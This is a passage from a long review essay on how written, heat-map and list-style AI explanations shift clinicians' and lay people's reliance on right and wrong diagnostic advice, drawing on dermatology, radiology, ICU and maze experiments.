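A written explanation can make people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from lay people judging photographs of moles. Primary care physicians in the same research seemed much harder to mislead, but their accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much. In another experiment, experienced radiologists followed most of an AI's mistakes when it presented its answer in one format and far fewer when it used another.

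### How text can persuade without informing

If an AI wrongly labels a harmless mole as melanoma and a language model explains the diagnosis, the explanation will probably be fluent and precise. People who write that way about skin lesions usually know something about them, so readers tend to take the style as a sign of competence. But a language model can write just as well in support of a wrong answer as a right one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent and resembles human reasoning, and warns that people may over-rely on such explanations even when they start from incorrect facts.

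The explanation also gives reasons for only one answer. In many systems, one model chooses the diagnosis and a language model then writes a justification for it, as in the chest X-ray experiment. If the diagnosis is melanoma, for example, the reader sees the reasons for it and has to think of the reasons against it herself.

An explanation can persuade readers of a wrong diagnosis without giving false reasons. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, to explain another model's diagnoses of skin conditions. The explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't there, but they often cited criteria that a lesion met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the AI mistook an atypical but benign mole for melanoma. The explanation matched the mole's features to the usual warning signs of melanoma,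 including asymmetry: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". An atypical mole can easily be lopsided, so a reader who checked this sentence against the photograph might confirm it and become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues suggest that text can also change how people see the image. A reader who has just read "irregular border" may see an ambiguous edge as irregular. Text also connects the image to the diagnosis for her, whereas she would have to work out what the coloured region of a heat map meant, or compare similar images herself. This is their interpretation, since the experiment recorded people's decisions but not what they noticed.

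A convincing explanation may also lead people to stop checking. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article about research outside medicine, quotes the researchers as saying that narratives substitute "persuasive text for independent verification". *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on misinformation in which deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones did.

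If text persuades in this way, it should make people follow both right and wrong advice more often. In signal detection terms, c falls while d′ stays about the same. Lack and colleagues see a similar pattern in clinical research, where almost every type of explanation can affect how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them distinguish right advice from wrong.

### The idea is older than language models

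In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested explanations that were phrased as reasons but gave no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, they compared these with real explanations in a prototype app that recommended food. People reported similar levels of trust with both. The study was small and measured trust, not reliance.

Two years later, Gagan Bansal and colleagues measured behaviour in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants worked with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks that included judging reviews and answering questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not increase the gain from working with the AI.

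### Lay people judging moles

The largest medical test of this mechanism is the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

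The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while the other three explained the prediction with either a heat map, similar images or text. Nobody saw two explanations, so the experiment tests the effect of the kind of explanation, not the number.

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole, with and without the AI. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

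| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so the drop in accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong also shows how much the AI misled people, beyond the mistakes they would have made alone.

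Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, and text increased both the most. Compared with a prediction with no explanation, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Accuracy still rose by 2.9 points overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, text would have lowered their overall accuracy.

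The extra harm from text is less certain than the table might suggest. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the 6.5-point difference is about 20 answers out of roughly 310 if the four groups were similar in size. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, text lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more than the plain prediction did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

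The quality of the text seemed to matter little to lay people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they would support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text had an advantage of about 12 points over heat maps and about nine over similar images. Zewe's MIT account of the published study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, perhaps because a vague sentence gives the reader little to contradict. The participants in the chest X-ray experiment, who had medical training, also seemed to pay less attention to whether text was correct than to whether heat maps were.

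When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay participants' confidence and their accuracy, so feeling uncertain became a less useful warning of a possible mistake.

The preprint's main figures match those that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports for the published version, including losses of 21.1 and 14.6 points for lay people. DHInsights describes some explanations as "intentionally low quality", but according to the preprint, the researchers used the language model's first output without selecting or editing it. The poor explanations were therefore ordinary model output, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

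### Physicians had less accuracy to lose

The physicians had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they entered up to three possible diagnoses, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Physicians benefited most from the plain prediction, which raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with a text explanation. But this difference was not significant (p = 0.268). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse with text to about four points better, so the experiment doesn't establish that physicians are better off without an explanation.

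Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any display. The estimated changes were between zero and 2.1 points, and none was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's mistakes.

But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for eczema, and the AI suggests psoriasis. If she changes her answer to psoriasis, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy on that case is still zero. If the physicians' unaided accuracy was about as low on the cases where the AI was wrong, adopting every one of its mistakes would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only about 11 points. The lay participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

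The physicians may also have been reluctant to follow the AI in general. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far less often than the AI's. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time. These results would fit physicians who often added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. This keeps a wrong suggestion from replacing their first diagnosis, but it also loses much of the benefit of a correct one.

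The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08), and this benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. This could be useful because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient.

The medical students did the same task as the physicians, which makes it easier to judge the effect of experience. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI did. Their share was an estimated 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

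However, people could receive this label without deferring to the AI, because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions and might have misdiagnosed those cases without AI too. The same problem affects the finding that lay people with the label were less accurate on their own (65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest). To avoid the label, a person had to get at least one case right that the AI got wrong, which is easier for someone who is good at the task.

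### Radiologists and the format of the text

The format of a written explanation may matter more than its length. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and gave their answers as free text.

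The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The plain output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words. Another output listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each, and averaged 209 words. The step-by-step output gave the reasoning that led to a single diagnosis, in about 189 words.

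Ranges in the table show how a figure varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. For the five-diagnosis list, "advice" means the top diagnosis.

| Output | AI accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five-diagnosis list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
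| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) |

Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice at least twice as often as those in the other groups, even though the list gave them alternatives, which one might expect to make them more careful. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes doctors feel they have considered every possibility, so they stop thinking of others. They cite earlier research in which people judged whether a diagram of possible causes was complete. This could explain why radiologists overlooked diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why so many chose the top one instead of the other four. The radiologists may have taken the ranking as a recommendation.

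Radiologists did best with the step-by-step format. Those who saw it were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), and they followed wrong advice about as often. The list and the step-by-step text were similar in length, so length can't explain the difference in their results.

But the radiologists in the step-by-step group also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. After adjusting for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, Spitzer and colleagues still found that step-by-step text had an advantage over the plain output (p = 0.016). It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

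The comparison of responses to wrong advice has a similar weakness. The AI was wrong in five cases with the plain output, seven with the list and four with the step-by-step text, so the groups didn't see the same mistakes. The list's extra mistakes could have been more tempting than the others. The gap is large, but it comes from only a few cases.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit of step-by-step text to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and catch errors, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. When the AI's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was incorrect and 90.8% if it was correct. If they had been checking each step closely, incorrect reasoning should have made them hesitate more. They may instead have recognised the right diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the AI's reasoning.

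### Text that readers can check against the question

Experiments with students suggest that written explanations are more useful when the problem is also in words. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) originally claimed that fluent explanations increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. They have since made the claim more cautious and renamed the paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

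In their first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either text or a heat map explaining it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

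A second study divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. Four of the groups had an AI that was wrong on four of the ten. The researchers counted how often students rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. Students who saw written explanations did so 16.2% of the time (about 13 of 80 chances), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

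The original paper said that text "substantially" suppressed recovery and reported a clear difference between displays (p < .001). That test included both groups of people and a simulated policy that sometimes accepted the AI's answer automatically. In the revision, the differences between displays are still in the direction of the original claim but are no longer significant (p = .055).

The results were quite different for LSAT questions, which require readers to analyse a written argument. Again the AI was right on six of ten questions, and each display had 20 students:

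| Display | Right advice followed | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With text from a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With text from human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's text helped students both accept right answers and overcome wrong ones, which persuasion alone can't explain. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it helps when the question and the explanation are both in words. A student can compare each step of the explanation with the passage, whereas in a visual puzzle she has to translate the words back into shapes.

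The result needs some caution. The paper's first version reported identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, which is unlikely for two different measures, so one may be a reporting error. The two tasks also used different AI models and explanations of different quality, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences mattered. Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions and did not find that explanations improved people's overall results.

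If the suggestion is right, though, it could matter in medicine. A doctor can fairly easily check a sentence about a patient's medication against the notes. But to check a sentence about a faint opacity on an X-ray, she has to decide whether the opacity is there, and the sentence she has just read may influence what she sees.

### Does expertise protect clinicians?

Orson Xu, the skin experiment's lead author, argues that an expert can evaluate an explanation against what she already knows, but for a less experienced user it may become "part of the evidence that convinces them" (quoted by Columbia DBMI). This account is reasonable, and the students' greater reliance on the AI supports it.

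It fits the physicians less well, because their unaided scores suggest they knew little about diagnosing these conditions from a photograph. They had more medical experience than the students, but they can't often have recognised the AI's mistakes by knowing the right diagnosis. Much of their apparent resistance may come from general caution about the AI, or from starting accuracy so low that it hid any harm.

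The chest X-ray experiment was less reassuring because participants with some medical training over-relied on written explanations. But the task probably made over-reliance easier to detect, because participants only had to say whether one suggested finding was present. When a physician has to name a disease from hundreds, following wrong advice often just replaces one wrong answer with another, which doesn't lower accuracy. So the two experiments don't directly contradict each other.

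Specialists can be persuaded too. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had more relevant training than the participants in either of those studies, but they still followed most of the wrong diagnoses that appeared at the top of a list. In the study of blood products, faculty were persuaded despite their seniority, although that study didn't separate right advice from wrong.

Specialists also differ in how they respond to explanations. In the melanoma study that used eye tracking, Chanda and colleagues found that 34 of the 76 dermatologists became more accurate when the AI's diagnosis came with explanations, 20 became less accurate and 22 didn't change.

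Expertise may protect clinicians from bad advice partly by making them more confident. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle study, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Experts will often be surer of their answers, so they should be harder to persuade. But confidence protects a doctor from bad advice only if her own answer is right, and if it is wrong, confidence makes her reject advice that would have helped.

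A doctor's resistance can also depend on when she sees the explanation. Xu and colleagues found signs that even physicians deferred more to text when it came before their own diagnosis, so a hospital can't assume that doctors who catch the AI's mistakes when they diagnose first will still catch them when they read the explanation first.

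## When a second explanation helps clinicians check the AI, and when it does not

A second explanation can help a clinician catch the AI's mistakes if it makes the advice easier to check. It can also do harm, because she may treat two explanations of one model as two opinions, or because reading them takes her attention off the patient. The chest X-ray experiment gives some support to the idea that a second explanation helps. Most other evidence on these mechanisms comes from people solving mazes or pricing apartments.

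### Whether the clinician can verify the answer

Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia, and its written explanation describes an opacity at the base of the right lung. If the heat map is warmest at the top of the left lung, the doctor can see that the map conflicts with the text before she examines either lung. If the map is warmest at the base of the right lung, it shows her where to look for the opacity. In both cases, she is cross-checking, which means using one explanation to test the other.

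*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, finding a route through a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. A list of influential features describes how the model reached its answer, but a doctor could accept every item on it without learning whether the answer is right.

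Fok and Weld collected results for 29 decision tasks and judged that the explanations allowed verification in only five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. They did not outperform both in 21 of the other 24 tasks, including the only medical one, choosing a treatment for sepsis. In the remaining three, they outperformed both, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results had been published, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

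For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. A heat map could lead a doctor to the lesion even if it misrepresents the model's computation. She could still be unable to tell whether the patient has pneumonia after seeing a perfectly faithful one.

Explanations in medicine can sometimes expose a mistake, but they can rarely confirm an answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to worry. But a highlight inside the lung doesn't show that the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld describe two reasons why even the chance of exposing mistakes often comes to little:

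- The AI may be wrong for a credible reason, as when it points to a real opacity that isn't pneumonia.
- The AI may be right for a bad reason, as when it detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain. A doctor who notices this may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time.

Comparing the map with the text is a limited check on the AI's advice. A conflict between them shows that something is wrong with an explanation, but the advice may still be right. In the chest X-ray experiment, adding a map to text made participants less willing to accept correct advice when its explanation was poor.

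Doctors have to act on some advice before they can verify it. For example, whether a patient will deteriorate tonight depends partly on things nobody has recorded, and a second explanation doesn't supply that missing information.

A second explanation may help more if it covers an alternative to the AI's answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because people can't compare it with anything, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit will. By the same reasoning, a map and a text that both argue for pneumonia wouldn't help a doctor decide between pneumonia and heart failure. Fok and Weld didn't test this conjecture.

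### Whether checking is worth the effort

Clinicians who can check an AI's advice won't necessarily do so. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, though not always consciously. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task alone.

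The team tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers. In the main task, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). These take a lot of effort to solve alone, so being able to trace a route saves people more work than it does in smaller mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted route but were harder to follow, and people who saw them over-relied about as much as people with no explanation.

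In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI's wrong advice. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

We can express the trade-off with a simple formula, which is a simplification of the team's account:

Checking time per mistake caught = time per check ÷ (share of advice that is wrong × share of mistakes that a check catches)

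In an invented example, an AI is wrong 30% of the time, and a doctor who checks its written explanation against the X-ray catches half of its mistakes. If each check takes 30 seconds, catching one mistake takes her 200 seconds on average. If a heat map shows her where to look and cuts each check to 10 seconds, it takes about 67. With an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, it takes 1,200 seconds without the map and 400 with it. The map saves two-thirds of her time in both cases, but she may still decide that checking the more accurate AI isn't worth it.

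The second explanation also takes time to read, so it has to save more time than it takes. A heat map seems more likely to do this than text. In the chest X-ray experiment, adding a map to text hardly lengthened the time per case, while adding text to a map lengthened it by several seconds. That fits the cost-benefit account, but total time doesn't show how much of it people spent checking.

The maze results don't transfer easily to clinicians. Everyone knows what a wall looks like, and the simulated AI's wrong routes always crossed one. A wrong diagnosis from an X-ray may have no such obvious sign. Vasconcelos and colleagues give good evidence that people will use an easy and decisive check when they have one. A heat map beside a paragraph of text probably provides such a check in some cases but not in others.

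### When two explanations agree

If the map and the text both look convincing, the doctor will feel surer of the diagnosis. How much surer she should feel depends on whether the text adds evidence or just repeats the map.

In another invented example, an AI is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. Its heat map looks convincing in 80% of the cases where the AI is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong. That gives 560 convincing maps with right advice and 120 with wrong advice. When the doctor sees a convincing map, the advice therefore has a 560 in 680 chance of being right, or 82%.

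The AI could also give a text explanation that looks convincing as often as the map does, in 80% of cases where the AI is right and 40% of cases where it is wrong. If the two are independent, then within each of these groups the text is just as likely to look convincing whether or not the map does. Among the cases where the map looks convincing, the text will then also look convincing in 448 of the 560 with right advice and 48 of the 120 with wrong advice. When both look convincing, the chance that the advice is right rises to 448 out of 496, or 90%.

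But if the text only describes the map, it will be convincing whenever the map is. The doctor sees two convincing explanations in the same 680 cases as before, and the advice still has an 82% chance of being right.

| What the doctor sees | Chance that the advice is right |
|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70% |
| One convincing explanation | 82% |
| Two convincing explanations, text always repeats the map | 82% |
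| Two convincing explanations, text repeats the map in a random half of cases | 86% |
| Two convincing explanations, independent | 90% |
| One convincing and one unconvincing explanation, independent | 61% |

A doctor who mistakes the repetition for independent evidence will believe that the advice is 90% likely to be right, when it is only 82% likely. She would expect about 66 mistakes among the 680 cases, but there would be 120. This false corroboration can change her decision. For example, if she would be right 85% of the time on her own in such cases, she should prefer her own judgement, but she will defer to the advice because she believes it is more accurate.

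When the text always repeats the map, she never gets the warning in the last row of the table, where one explanation looks convincing and the other doesn't. If the explanations are independent, that conflict should lower her confidence to 61%, below where it started, because a convincing explanation doubles the odds that the advice is right and an unconvincing one cuts them to a third. The advice is still more likely right than wrong, so the conflict is a reason to look again, not to reject the diagnosis.

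In practice, explanations of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If a classifier mistakes the shadow of a rib for an opacity, the heat map will probably highlight the shadow, and a language model asked to justify the diagnosis may well describe an opacity there. Agreement between two explanation methods may be some evidence that both describe the model accurately, but the diagnosis can still be wrong.

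Developers can also deliberately make explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way of training models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree, to spare users confusing conflicts. But a clinician who didn't know about the training could take the agreement as a sign that the advice was sound.

The example also shows why over-reliance is hard to count. Even with two independent and convincing explanations, the advice is wrong about one time in ten. A doctor who follows the advice in those cases has over-relied by the usual definition, even though she made sensible use of what she saw. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, which they call "strategy-graded" reliance. By that standard, her decision was reasonable if her estimate of the AI's accuracy was reasonable.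 False corroboration is harmful because it inflates that estimate.

In the used-car experiment, the closest behavioural test, people followed the AI more when its two separate conclusions agreed, although agreement didn't make the AI more accurate. The evidence from clinicians is only suggestive. Those prescribing blood products moved further towards the AI's answer when a written interpretation was added to the SHAP plot. They may have counted the same evidence twice, or may just have found the text easier to understand than the plot.

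### Why explanations of the same prediction disagree

Explanations often disagree for reasons other than an AI error, which makes disagreement less useful as a warning. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 said these often disagreed in some way. For example, two methods might list different top features, or one might show bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal while the other showed it counting against it.

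The team then compared six explanation methods on several models. With a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of their top words at the same rank. On photographs, the rankings from two methods that scored whole regions had a correlation of 0.90, while those from two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Each comparison used the same model and predictions, so differences in the advice can't explain the conflicts.

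Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason. They show that eight common methods all do a version of the same thing:

Explanation = the simple model that best matches the AI's behaviour on altered versions of the case

The methods differ in how they alter the case and in how they measure the match, so they can give different scores for the same alarm without either being wrong. For example, an alarm might go off if a patient's lactate is high or her blood pressure is low. If she has both, a method called occlusion, which removes one input at a time, gives each a score of zero because the other still sets off the alarm. SHAP averages over combinations of inputs and gives each half the credit.

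Han and colleagues also prove that no single explanation of this type can be accurate for every way of altering the case, unless the AI is simple enough for the explanation to reproduce. No method is therefore best in general. Their theory doesn't cover Grad-CAM or written explanations, so it doesn't directly apply when a heat map conflicts with text. That conflict may have a simpler cause, since a separate language model often writes the text.

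This weakens the case for treating every conflict as a warning that the AI may be wrong. In the probability example, a conflict lowered the chance that the advice was right because unconvincing explanations were three times as common when the AI was wrong. If a particular kind of conflict is equally common with right and wrong advice, seeing one should leave the doctor's estimate that the advice is right at 70%. A hospital can't know which applies without measuring how often its own system's explanations conflict when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

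People who work with these methods don't have a good way of resolving conflicts either. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for their choice were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Another third were about the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Of the 14 who had seen such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no method.

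### What intensive care staff say about conflicting explanations

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this problem. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger a hospital's early warning score. For each alert, two explanation methods listed the three factors that contributed most.

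The interviews used two patients. For the first, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the warning, but none of the other method's three factors did. For the second, both methods included the vital sign that had triggered the warning but ranked it differently.

The clinicians weren't very concerned about the conflicts as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said or implied that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to staff to find out what was happening. Three participants said that different evidence can lead to the same decision. But three also warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information out of context might be enough "to make me less certain".

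Their relaxed attitude makes sense for this kind of alert. Twelve participants said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they should weigh the explanation alongside everything else they knew. If a nurse is going to the bedside anyway, it doesn't matter much whether the alert lists breathing rate or blood pressure as the reason. Examining the patient also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model, so it avoids false corroboration. A doctor reading an X-ray may have no equally quick way to get independent evidence.

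Both alerts in the study were correct, though. Rahman and colleagues chose them partly so that clinicians wouldn't dismiss a good prediction because of a flawed explanation. The interviews therefore can't show whether a conflict would help anyone notice a false alert. They also recorded what people said about a prototype, and none of them had used AI-based decision support before.

Twelve participants said that their trust depended on how well the system agreed with their own thinking, and one neonatal doctor preferred one method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". But if a doctor and the AI share a mistake, choosing the explanation she agrees with could lead her to ignore the one that might have corrected her.

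### When more information hides a mistake

Even accurate, independent explanations take attention. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which several thousand people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's internal workings (a "clear" model), and others saw only its predictions.

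People shown the clear model were less likely to correct its large mistakes, although one might expect seeing how a model works to help them notice errors. These mistakes occurred with unusual apartments, and the researchers suspected that people had so much to look at that they missed what was odd about the apartment itself. A fourth experiment tested this explanation, and people who saw the clear model again corrected fewer of its large mistakes.

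The team then reanalyzed its first two experiments. People who saw the most information, a clear model with eight inputs, made the least accurate price estimates and were also the worst at predicting the model's output. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the repeated finding about large mistakes.

The study compared a model's visible workings with no explanation, so it doesn't test the effect of adding a second explanation. Its participants also weren't experts. Clinicians have years of practice at spotting what is unusual about a patient, which should protect them to some degree, but they work with interruptions and time pressure that people in an online experiment don't face. The finding most likely to carry over seems to be the general risk that a clinician busy reading about the model will overlook something in the patient's data.

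The form of the second explanation may matter as much as its length. A heat map overlaid on an X-ray keeps the doctor looking at the image, although it may draw her attention away from areas it doesn't highlight. She has to look away from the image to read a paragraph beside it. The evidence from clinicians is mixed. The fullest breast-scan display seemed to burden them, but text added to a SHAP plot did not.

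Half the participants in the Australian interviews wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Half also thought that a good explanation could relieve overload by sorting through information for them. A second explanation could relieve overload if it saves clinicians a search, or add to it if it gives them another thing to interpret.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism predicts a different pattern of responses when a hospital adds a second explanation:

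| Mechanism | Right advice | Wrong advice | Evidence from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | Followed about as often, or less if an explanation is poor | Followed less | Adding a map to text had this pattern in the chest X-ray experiment |
| False corroboration | Followed more | Followed more | Adding text to a SHAP plot increased reliance, but the study didn't separate right advice from wrong |
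| Added load | Hard to predict | Followed more, because mistakes are easier to miss | The fullest breast-scan display was slower and harder to use, but always came last |

In signal detection terms, cross-checking should raise d′, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, while load should lower it. False corroboration should mainly lower c, making clinicians more willing to follow any advice.

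None of these clinician experiments isolated a mechanism. The chest X-ray result fits cross-checking, but doctors might not have compared the map with the text at all. For instance, the map's poor reputation could have made them more sceptical of the whole display. Adding text to a map made little difference to over-reliance in that experiment. The text may have had no effect, or it may have helped some doctors check the map while reassuring others who didn't, so that the effects cancelled out.

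A better test would apply the used-car design to clinicians. The explanations would agree in some cases and conflict in others, and the AI would be equally accurate in both. If doctors followed the advice more when the explanations agreed, they would be relying on agreement that doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. Eye tracking would help identify cross-checking, because a doctor comparing a sentence with a heat map has to look from the sentence to the place it describes.

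## Design choices that separate over-reliance from appropriate reliance

Developers can change when the AI's advice appears, what clinicians must do before seeing it, and what evidence comes with it. Several of these choices reduced over-reliance in experiments, but the clearest reduction was among online workers choosing ingredients for a meal. The results from clinicians are weaker, and some designs made people more wary of right advice as well as wrong advice.

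### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, meaning she starts from that answer and adjusts too little. If she records her own diagnosis first, the AI's answer can't influence it, and she can compare the two afterwards.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's advice. The radiologists read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. The AI gave answers and confidence scores but no further explanation. Eleven radiologists saw these from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own answers.

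In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's advice from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who decided first. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, radiologists who saw the advice from the start were 62% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 66% for those who decided first. When the AI was right, accuracy was 96% for those who saw the advice from the start and 94% for those who decided first.

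With so few radiologists, chance could easily explain these differences. Taken at face value, they imply that deciding first gives higher average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Even with a more accurate AI, a hospital might prefer that radiologists decide first if following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Almost all the extra agreement came from non-urgent findings. The order made little difference for flagged findings that needed immediate care (67% versus 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

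Radiologists took about three minutes per image whether they decided before or after seeing the AI's answer. But those who decided first found the AI less useful, and they changed their answer in only 5% of the cases where it disagreed with the AI's. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they under-relied on it in some of the cases where they kept their answer.

Clinicians who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can still change their minds and use good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of ear images, clinicians decided first, then saw the AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, they accepted the AI's answer 79% of the time, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, only 32% of their final diagnoses were correct. Because everyone in the study decided first, it can't show how much that order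 affected the results.

Xu and colleagues also varied the order in their skin experiments. They report in their abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and primary care physicians when the AI was wrong. Their detailed results are less clear-cut, since final accuracy across all cases did not differ by order in either group.

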